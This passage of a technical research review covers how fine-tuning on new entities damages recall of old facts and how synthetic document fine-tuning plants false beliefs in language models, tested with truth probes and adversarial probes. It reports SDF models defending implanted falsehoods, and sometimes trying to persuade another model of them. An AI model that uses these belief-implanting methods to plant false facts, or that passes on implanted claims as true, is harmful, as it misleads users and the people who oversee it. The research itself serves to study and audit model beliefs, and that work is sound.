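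| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Training only the attention blocks protects the old facts but teaches the model almost none of the new ones, which is useful when developers want to teach a format without teaching facts. The paper's appendix states that training the whole attention block fails to protect old facts, but the reported accuracies contradict this. The results for MLP blocks agree with Zucchet and colleagues' conclusion that writing into those blocks is the slow part of learning about new people.

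Self-distillation allows the model to learn the new facts too. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts and kept a frozen copy of it, the teacher. They then trained on the full mixture with an additional loss term, which grows as the model's probabilities for the next token move away from the teacher's:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}\!\left(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}}\right)$$

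The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It compares probabilities, whereas the self-distillation by Dai and colleagues pulls one layer's vectors toward another's. Penalizing weight changes worked much less well, and accuracy on old facts was 83% or lower unless the penalty also prevented the model from learning the new ones. Applying the KL term to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position protected the old facts as well as the full version did, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection. This fits the idea that the damage consists of competing answers gaining probability.

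The remedies also helped in ordinary instruction training on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with standard training, 1.7 points below with self-distillation, and 0.9 points below with attention-only training. The test had only 229 factual questions, so the small difference between the two remedies is not meaningful.

### Weaker attention to the name

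Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trace the loss to attention. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, major and university, and taught 2,000 of them to Qwen2.5 1.5B by continuing its pretraining on their biographies. The "old" facts in this study are therefore also about taught entities. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on questions about 1,000 of these people and tested it on the other 1,000. In some versions, they replaced the people in the fine-tuning questions about one attribute with people the model had never read about.

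When the birth-year questions were about unknown people, accuracy on the test people's birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on their other attributes barely changed, falling by at most about three points across all four versions. On real-world questions, accuracy fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%. The damage depended both on the number of unknown facts and on whether the training data also contained known facts about the same attribute. Without those known facts, even a few unknown ones did serious damage.

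Dang and colleagues found that presenting the questions and answers as plain text, as in continued pretraining, did not prevent the damage either, and that the damage grew with the number of weight updates. With their default batch size, accuracy on birth years was 65.5% after training on known people and 56.0% after training on unknown ones. With a batch size of 1, which means many more updates, accuracy was 41.9% and 1.9%.

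To look for a cause, the team measured how much attention the model paid to the tokens of a person's name as it produced the first token of the answer, averaged over layers 12 to 24 of 28. As the share of unknown people in the training data rose, attention to the name and accuracy both fell. Training on known people strengthened attention to names instead.

The causal test is less convincing. Dang and colleagues added a penalty for changing the outputs of the attention blocks, which reduced the damage on both the affected attribute and the real-world questions. But on the real-world questions, attention to the names fell even further with the penalty than without it, so restored attention to the name can't fully explain the improvement. Attention outputs depend on what the heads read and write as well as where they attend, so the penalty may have worked by limiting changes to what they read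 and write.

One proposed remedy, KnownPatch, adds a small amount of known material at the end of training. In a worst-case test, all the earlier training questions were about unknown people, and the final 5, 10 or 20% were about known ones. Accuracy on the old facts was consistently higher than when the same questions were shuffled together. With 20%, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known people, and slightly exceeded it on the real-world questions. Attention to names also rose. The remedy also helped with attributes that the final questions did not cover. The main comparisons measure only old facts, so they don't show whether the late known questions made the model forget some of what it had just learned.

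Training a model on unknown people lowers its accuracy more on questions worded like the training questions than on questions similar in meaning. In tests with reasoning questions, accuracy fell by 25.6% on the same question type, by 16.6% on questions with nearly the same words but a different meaning (for example, "odd" changed to "even"), and by 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words.

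### Recall that collapses and returns

Zheng and colleagues (2025) used the term *spurious forgetting* for losses of old knowledge that brief training on a few old examples can undo. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where old facts return without such examples, through continued training on the new facts alone.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on 4,000 invented people with six attributes each. They split the possible answers for each attribute, such as employers, into two lists. The 2,000 people in group A had answers from list A, and the 2,000 in group B had answers from list B. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people. When the new people's answers came from both lists, recall of both old groups declined slowly. When the answers came only from list B, recall of group B was mostly unaffected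 at first, while recall of group A went through three phases.

1. In the collapse, recall of group A dropped to 12% within about 50 steps.
2. In the recovery, it partly returned as the model learned the new facts, although the training data contained nothing about group A.
3. In the erosion, it declined again, slowly and permanently.

At the lowest point, the right answer still ranked first among the answers on list A for 86% of group A's facts. The model still had those facts, but it now ranked the answers on list B higher for everyone.

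To explain this, the team built a minimal network in which every fact's key has a shared part $\mu$ and an individual part $e_i$:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. In a real model, the shared part could come from the wording that all questions about employers use. Since all the new answers are on list B, the training corrections initially agree that answers on list B should become more likely. Through $\mu$, these corrections move the internal vectors of the old facts too:

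$$\dot h_a \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta_B$$

Here $\dot h_a$ is how fast the vector of old fact $a$ moves, and $\bar\delta_B$ is the average error signal from the new facts. The vectors of all old facts move in the same way, so they keep their positions relative to one another.

The recovery of old facts depends on normalization, a standard step in transformers that rescales each vector to a fixed length. For example, if the individual part of a vector has length 3 and the common shift adds a perpendicular part of length 4, the total length is 5. After rescaling, the individual part has 60% of the vector's length, down from 100% before the shift. Early in training, shrinking the individual parts helps with the new facts, because those parts still point to wrong answers. Once they point to the right answers, the shift weakens a useful signal, so training reduces the shift and the old facts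 reappear. Without normalization, the minimal network never recovered them.

Palit and colleagues confirmed the role of the shift in the transformer by subtracting the average change in the old facts' answer scores. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline, which came from changes specific to each fact. When the minimal network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer of a random new fact. Kaplan and colleagues describe this kind of interference.

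The same thing happened in a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B. The team tracked 422 facts, 87% of which the model recalled before fine-tuning. They then taught it either invented people with random employers, cities, countries and languages, or real products whose manufacturers it did not know. They also tested whether a single pattern of weight changes caused the loss of recall. A matrix of weight changes is a sum of simple patterns (singular components), and they removed the strongest one from each of 112 matrices, which took away about 15% of the squared size of a typical update.

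| New entities | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts, strongest pattern removed | New facts recalled | New facts, strongest pattern removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. The edit also makes the model forget some of the new facts, so it isn't a practical fix. But it does more than undo training. With real products, when both models recalled 66% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 79% of the old facts and the unedited model recalled 72%.

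With real products, recall of the old facts did not return by itself. Palit and colleagues attribute this to the names. The name of a type of car, for example, hints at a carmaker, so the shared shift keeps helping the model choose among the new answers and training never reverses it. An invented person's name gives no such hint. Recall did recover with invented people, but only slightly, and after 400 steps the model trained on them still recalled fewer old facts than the one trained on products. The two datasets also differ in other ways, and the team tested only one pretrained model.

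### Overwritten or hidden?

In all three studies, the loss of old facts depends on what the new facts share with them, whether names, wording or the region of possible answers. The studies reach different conclusions about whether the old facts are gone.

Interference between similar entities explains the experiment with invented places better than a shared shift does. The identifiers appeared in the same question as the name-like places, so a shift tied to the question's wording should have done similar damage in both cases. The countries of the new places were also spread roughly evenly and overlapped with the old answers. Palit and colleagues found only a slow decline under that condition, so a strong shared shift is unlikely here.

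When recall of old facts drops before the model has learned the new ones, a temporary shift explains the drop better than interference or overwriting. OLMo could no longer recall most of its old facts when it could recall only 3% of the new ones. If interference built up with each new fact, recall should not drop this early, or recover later without any old facts in the training data. Overwriting cannot explain why removing one pattern from each weight update restores most of the old facts. KnownPatch also fits a temporary shift, because a few questions about one attribute would be unlikely to restore overwritten facts about another.

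It is less clear what hides the facts in that case. The weights that determine where attention goes accounted for 11% of the shift in the attention-only transformer and 3% in a version with MLP blocks. The weights that determine what the network writes accounted for most of the rest. These results could be consistent with the account by Dang and colleagues, despite seeming to conflict with it, because attention to a name can weaken even if the weights that direct it stay the same, when other weights change the vectors they act on. Neither study tested this possibility.

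Damage to old facts from teaching new entities is evidence of shared storage only if it remains after the shared shift is removed and is worst for the old entities most similar to the new ones. An absence of damage is weak evidence against shared storage, since two entities with dissimilar keys can share one weight matrix without disturbing each other. A useful experiment would teach name-like places and identifiers, with the answers for each either spread over all countries or limited to a few that the tested old facts don't use. If the identifiers damaged old facts only when their answers were limited, the damage would come from the shift and not from any resemblance between the names.

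## Are facts implanted by synthetic documents represented as true?

Teaching a model new entities can accidentally damage old facts. Researchers usually use synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) to replace an old fact deliberately, such as the right oven temperature for cakes. Afterward, the model may use the false temperature just as it uses facts from pretraining, or it may have learned only to repeat what the documents state while its activations still represent the claim as false.

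Slocum and colleagues designed their tests to tell these cases apart. They measure belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one from pretraining, and divide it into three parts. Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't ask about it. Robustness is whether it keeps to the fact under scrutiny and argument. The third is whether its activations for the implanted claim resemble those for true statements. Saying that a model "believes" a claim means only that it passes tests like these.

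### Prompting, weight editing and SDF

The team chose 24 false claims at four levels of plausibility, from events after the end of the training data to contradictions of basic science. They implanted each claim in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with three methods. For prompting, a Claude model wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the team kept the one that worked best. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes weight matrices so that a subject leads to a new answer, such as 450°F instead of 350°F. AlphaEdit works on short statements, so the team split each description of the false world into single sentences. For SDF, they trained the model on the usual equal mixture of synthetic documents and web pages.

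Three tests measured how generally the model applied the implanted claim. In the first, the model did a task where the claim matters indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven. In the second, it answered a question about a consequence of the claim, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries. In the third, it made a rough estimate that depends on the claim through several steps, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens. Another language model judged whether each answer was consistent with the false claim or with the truth, and ambiguous answers were left out.

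Both prompting and SDF passed these tests, though both did worse on the least plausible claims. After training on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity, a model even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest.

The methods differed more in robustness. The team told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on a false claim and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while SDF models usually kept it, except for some of the least plausible claims, and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised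 it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and varied how long it reasoned before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens. The model changed its position while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. They note that reasoning training may not teach models to question what they have learned, so future models could behave differently.

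A model could pass many of these tests by pretending to believe the false claim. To check this, the team told a model without SDF training to pretend that the claim was true. It answered ordinary questions as if the claim were true, but did poorly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. When a wrong answer would cause harm, it also gave up the claim far more often than SDF models did, at least for moderately plausible claims. These results are good evidence against simple role-play, but they don't rule it out. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that role-play and sensitivity to context remain concerns for claims implanted through SDF, and that establishing whether a model believes such a claim is about as hard as establishing whether it believes anything else.

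SDF models often went back to the true facts when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of them. But a search result supporting the false claim moved the model without SDF about as strongly in the other direction, even though it had learned the true fact in pretraining. The SDF models' reversals therefore don't show that the implanted claims are unusually shallow.

### What the truth probes measured

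Slocum and colleagues trained truth probes, which are linear classifiers that label statements as true or false from a model's activations. They used 200 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, each with a true or a false answer attached, and read the activation vector at the final token after layer 35 of the edited 70-billion-parameter model. The probes also worked on other collections of simple true and false statements.

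They then took questions about the implanted claims and made two statements from each, one with the implanted answer and one with the original answer. If $p$ is the probe's probability that a statement is true, the score over $n$ questions is

$$\text{implanted belief rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\,p(s_q^{\text{implanted}}) > 0.5 \ \text{ and } \ p(s_q^{\text{original}}) < 0.5\,\right]$$

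The bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. For example, the probe must classify "450°F" as true and "350°F" as false. If it classifies both as true, the bracket equals 0.

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) scored high on this measure for most claims, except the least plausible ones. Prompting also scored high, even though prompted models often dropped the claim when challenged. The standard probe therefore doesn't show that training has stored a claim durably, because a convincing text in the prompt is enough to make the probe classify a statement as true.

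Slocum and colleagues used a stricter test, which they call adversarial probing, to check whether any single direction in the activations could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B. The test also included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. Because the training data included other implanted falsehoods labelled as false, the probe could learn whatever they had in common.

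The adversarial probes identified most implanted falsehoods, including all the technical ones and those that contradicted basic science. They missed only SDF claims about recent events, namely all those about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. So the most plausible SDF claims were linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge in this model, while the others were distinguishable even when the model behaved as if they were true.

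A probe may distinguish implanted facts for reasons other than the model disbelieving them. The training set included implanted true facts so that the probe wouldn't merely learn to recognise synthetic text. When the team left them out, the probe detected more of the claims about earlier events, so SDF apparently marks a fact as recently learned from synthetic documents. The team also used a sparse autoencoder to find out which features a similar probe relied on. Some responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, some to hypothetical scenarios such as a snail crawling around the moon, and others to things being normal or typical. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than web text did, so the probe may have partly detected the documents' style.

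SDF also works better the more plausible the model found a claim before fine-tuning. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the probability the original model gave to the false option in a two-choice question explained almost 60% of the variation between claims in how well SDF worked, on most tests. The model's own 1-to-10 rating of a claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor. Claims about events after the cutoff have an advantage because nothing in pretraining contradicts them. Nothing in pretraining contradicts facts about an invented person either, so it should be easy to get the model to represent them as true.

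### Consistency matters more than realism

The team also tested which properties of the documents matter. They started with poor documents that contradicted the intended story, supported it only vaguely, or contained placeholders like "[Name Here]", and had Claude revise them with a different aim each time. Making the documents consistent with the story and having them state it directly improved the results a lot. Making them more realistic did much less. The original Llama model rated most of the documents as highly synthetic, but training on them still changed its answers.

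The model learned a claim equally well whether the documents named famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the result on some tests. The model learned most claims from 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and the least plausible claims benefited from more. For one such claim, about a comment in computer code, repeating 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones for the same number of training steps lowered belief from 80% to 50%.

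Synthetic conversations worked as well as documents when the loss covered both the user's and the assistant's words, but less well when it covered only the assistant's. This fits the explanation that the reversal curse comes from the training objective.

### When the documents state that the claim is false

Slocum and colleagues put a disclaimer at the top of every synthetic document saying it was false, and in a second version also listed which parts were false. This reduced belief only in the least plausible claims, even though the models easily recognised the documents as false when asked about them directly. The implanting failed completely only when the training examples were conversations in which a system prompt told the model to pretend the claim was true.

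In May 2026, researchers who had run a larger set of experiments named the effect "negation neglect". They wrote documents about six invented claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics, and added several sentences before and after each document stating that the story was fabricated. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B on each claim and asked each copy 50 questions.

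| What the model received | Average belief in the claims |
|---|---|
| No training on the claim | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| The documents with warnings in the prompt, no training | 15.3% |

As with the reversal curse, the model handled a text in its prompt correctly but learned something different from the same text in training. Warnings around every sentence about the claim didn't help either. Adding the true account, such as the name of the real winner, lowered belief to 39.9%. Putting the denial in the same sentence as the claim ("Ed Sheeran did not win") reduced belief to 0% and 7% for the two claims tested.

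A further experiment helps explain why this happens. The researchers trained a smaller Qwen model on documents with warnings and, at the same time, on the original model's answers to 150 questions about the claim. Those answers denied the claim or didn't mention it. The model learned to deny the claim, and it predicted the documents just as well as a model trained without the answers. When the researchers removed the answers and continued training on the documents, the model's belief in the claim quickly rose again. A model can therefore learn the documents without coming to believe the claim, but training on the documents alone moves it away from that solution. The researchers don't know where this bias comes from, and they tested the model's answers, not its activations.

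*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) reports the same failure for documents labelled as fiction, and proposes a pretrained module that edits the training gradients so that the model also learns the label. In informal experiments, gabeorosan, a LessWrong user, found that a plain denial had little effect, while attributing a document to a known fiction author or adding a denial by a credible expert reduced belief significantly. Researchers can't rely on a fiction label to stop a model from treating an invented person as real.

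### A false fact supplied in the prompt

Prompt-conditioned SDF trains a single model to accept any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt, so researchers don't have to train a new model for each claim. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on facts that weren't in its training data. An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact and didn't cite the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

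The method came close to standard SDF on causal questions and estimates, but fell short in practical tasks, where the model more often mentioned the prompt. After two rebuttals, the original model still held to a false fact from its prompt in 0.6% of conversations, and the prompt-conditioned model did so in 47%. Models trained with standard SDF did so even more often. Further reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt, raised the 47% to 55%. That reward closely resembles the main measure of belief, so the model may have improved partly by learning not to mention the source.

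The paper used the Jacobian lens to look for signs of disbelief that the answers don't reveal. This lens refines the logit lens by first applying a fitted linear map that approximates how the remaining layers would change the vector. The paper counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false" or "wrong", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count over layers 16 to 28, measured when the model has just read the whole fact.

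| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity words among the top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Standard SDF | The false fact it learned | 0.006 |
| Standard SDF | A false fact it did not learn | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False, absent from training | 0.013 |

By this measure, a fact implanted with standard SDF looks the same as a true one. So does a false fact in the prompt-conditioned model, even though that model gave up such facts in about half of the conversations. Within that model, the readout didn't predict which facts it would keep after the rebuttals (correlation 0.03). Training also lowered the readout for false statements outside the marked part of the prompt, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. The absence of falsity words is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep a claim.

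### How far an implanted claim spreads

A fact from pretraining is connected to others, so a claim that the model represents as true should change related statements too. A set of probing experiments posted online, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, tested this in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. It used a mass-mean probe, whose direction is the difference between the average activations for true and false statements:

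$$p(x) = \sigma\!\left((\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}})^{\top} x\right)$$

Here $x$ is the activation for a statement, $\mu_{\text{true}}$ and $\mu_{\text{false}}$ are the two averages, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The probe was trained on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

The experiments implanted three implausible claims: that cake batter should be made with frozen butter (along with other false baking advice), that a dwarf planet called MakeMake II was discovered in 2024, and that the results of mathematical expressions depend on one's location. For each claim, the author wrote 20 statements that would be more likely if it were true (for the planet, that science curricula have changed) and their negations. The table gives the probe's score for each claim before training and the changes afterwards.

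| Claim | Model | Claim before training | Change in claim | Change in related statements | Change in their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking | 3B | 0.27 | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Baking | 8B | 0.09 | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics | 3B | 0.68 | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Mathematics | 8B | 0.40 | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

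The implanted claim always moved toward true, though the baking claim in the larger model ended at 0.47, still slightly on the false side. In the smaller model, related statements became more likely for all three claims, but unrelated statements shifted as well. Unrelated statements shifted less in the larger model, but only the mathematics claim clearly spread to related statements. The baking claim rose by 0.38 in that model without a matching change in the statements that should follow from it. These results come from small models and 20 statements per group. The claims were also of the kind that Slocum and colleagues found hardest to implant, so more plausible claims may spread further.

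The training also reduced the separation between true and false statements in general. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between the average scores of plainly true and plainly false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. The gap stayed at 0.88 or 0.89 after training on two sets of ordinary conversations, but fell to 0.75 after training on mathematics problems, which weren't false. A narrow or unusual topic may therefore be enough to reduce the gap, even without false content.

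The same blurring could also explain why related statements with extreme scores moved more than those near the middle, because high scores fall and low scores rise when the scale shrinks. But unrelated statements showed no such trend, so shrinkage can't be the whole explanation.

### Claims about invented entities

Almost all of these claims concern things the models had already learned about, such as cakes, gravity or the Olympics. The truth probes also score whole statements, usually from the vector at the last token, after the model has processed both the entity and the claim. A high score means the probe classifies the statement as true, but it doesn't show that the vector at a new name contains facts about the entity. The model could instead retrieve those facts at the end of the statement, as in the recall pathway of the film experiments. A few experiments involved invented entities,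 but they didn't include measurements of the vector at the name.

MakeMake II is the probing study's clearest example of the problem with using a truth score. The target statement, that a new dwarf planet had been discovered in 2024, sounds plausible without any knowledge of the object. The probe scored it 0.94 for one model and 0.85 for the other before either had read any of the 60,000 documents. The rise of 0.05 to 0.09 after training can't show that either model had formed a representation of MakeMake II.

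Slocum and colleagues also put invented people in their background stories. The story for one claim, that traders unconsciously set prices by the Fibonacci sequence, included a fictional researcher called Elena Marconi. When told to fix a trading algorithm, the SDF model cited her 2018 research without being asked about her. It had learned to produce her name in the right context, but this example doesn't show what it could say about her if given only her name.

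Fluent detail is also weak evidence that a model represents an implanted fact as true. In one transcript from the prompt-conditioned experiments, the prompt mentioned an invented economic rule, the "Wicksell-Haberler Theorem" of 1929, in a single sentence. The model added who had established it, at which institution, and how the US Federal Reserve had applied it in 1937. It could make up these details from what it had learned about real economists and central banks.

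The same paper repeated the real-or-fictional test used by Nutter and colleagues on 24 invented names that none of the models had been taught, such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River. The original Qwen3-8B gave these names an average probability of 0.8% of being real. After standard SDF on a single false claim, the average across 25 separately trained models was 34.3%. The prompt-conditioned model's average was 11.6%. Famous fictional names rose only from 0.2% to 6.3% after standard SDF. If a taught name also scored 34%, we could not infer from the score what the model had learned about it.

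The negation experiments included documents saying that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, was not a dentist. After training, the model denied in open answers that he was one, but still tended to write "dentist" when filling a gap in a sentence about him. Its overall belief rate was 7%, which fell to 1.6% when the researchers excluded words about dentistry from the loss. They conclude that training on the denials had linked his name to the profession. A truth probe could therefore class "Brennan Holloway is a dentist" as false even if words about dentistry ranked high at his name.
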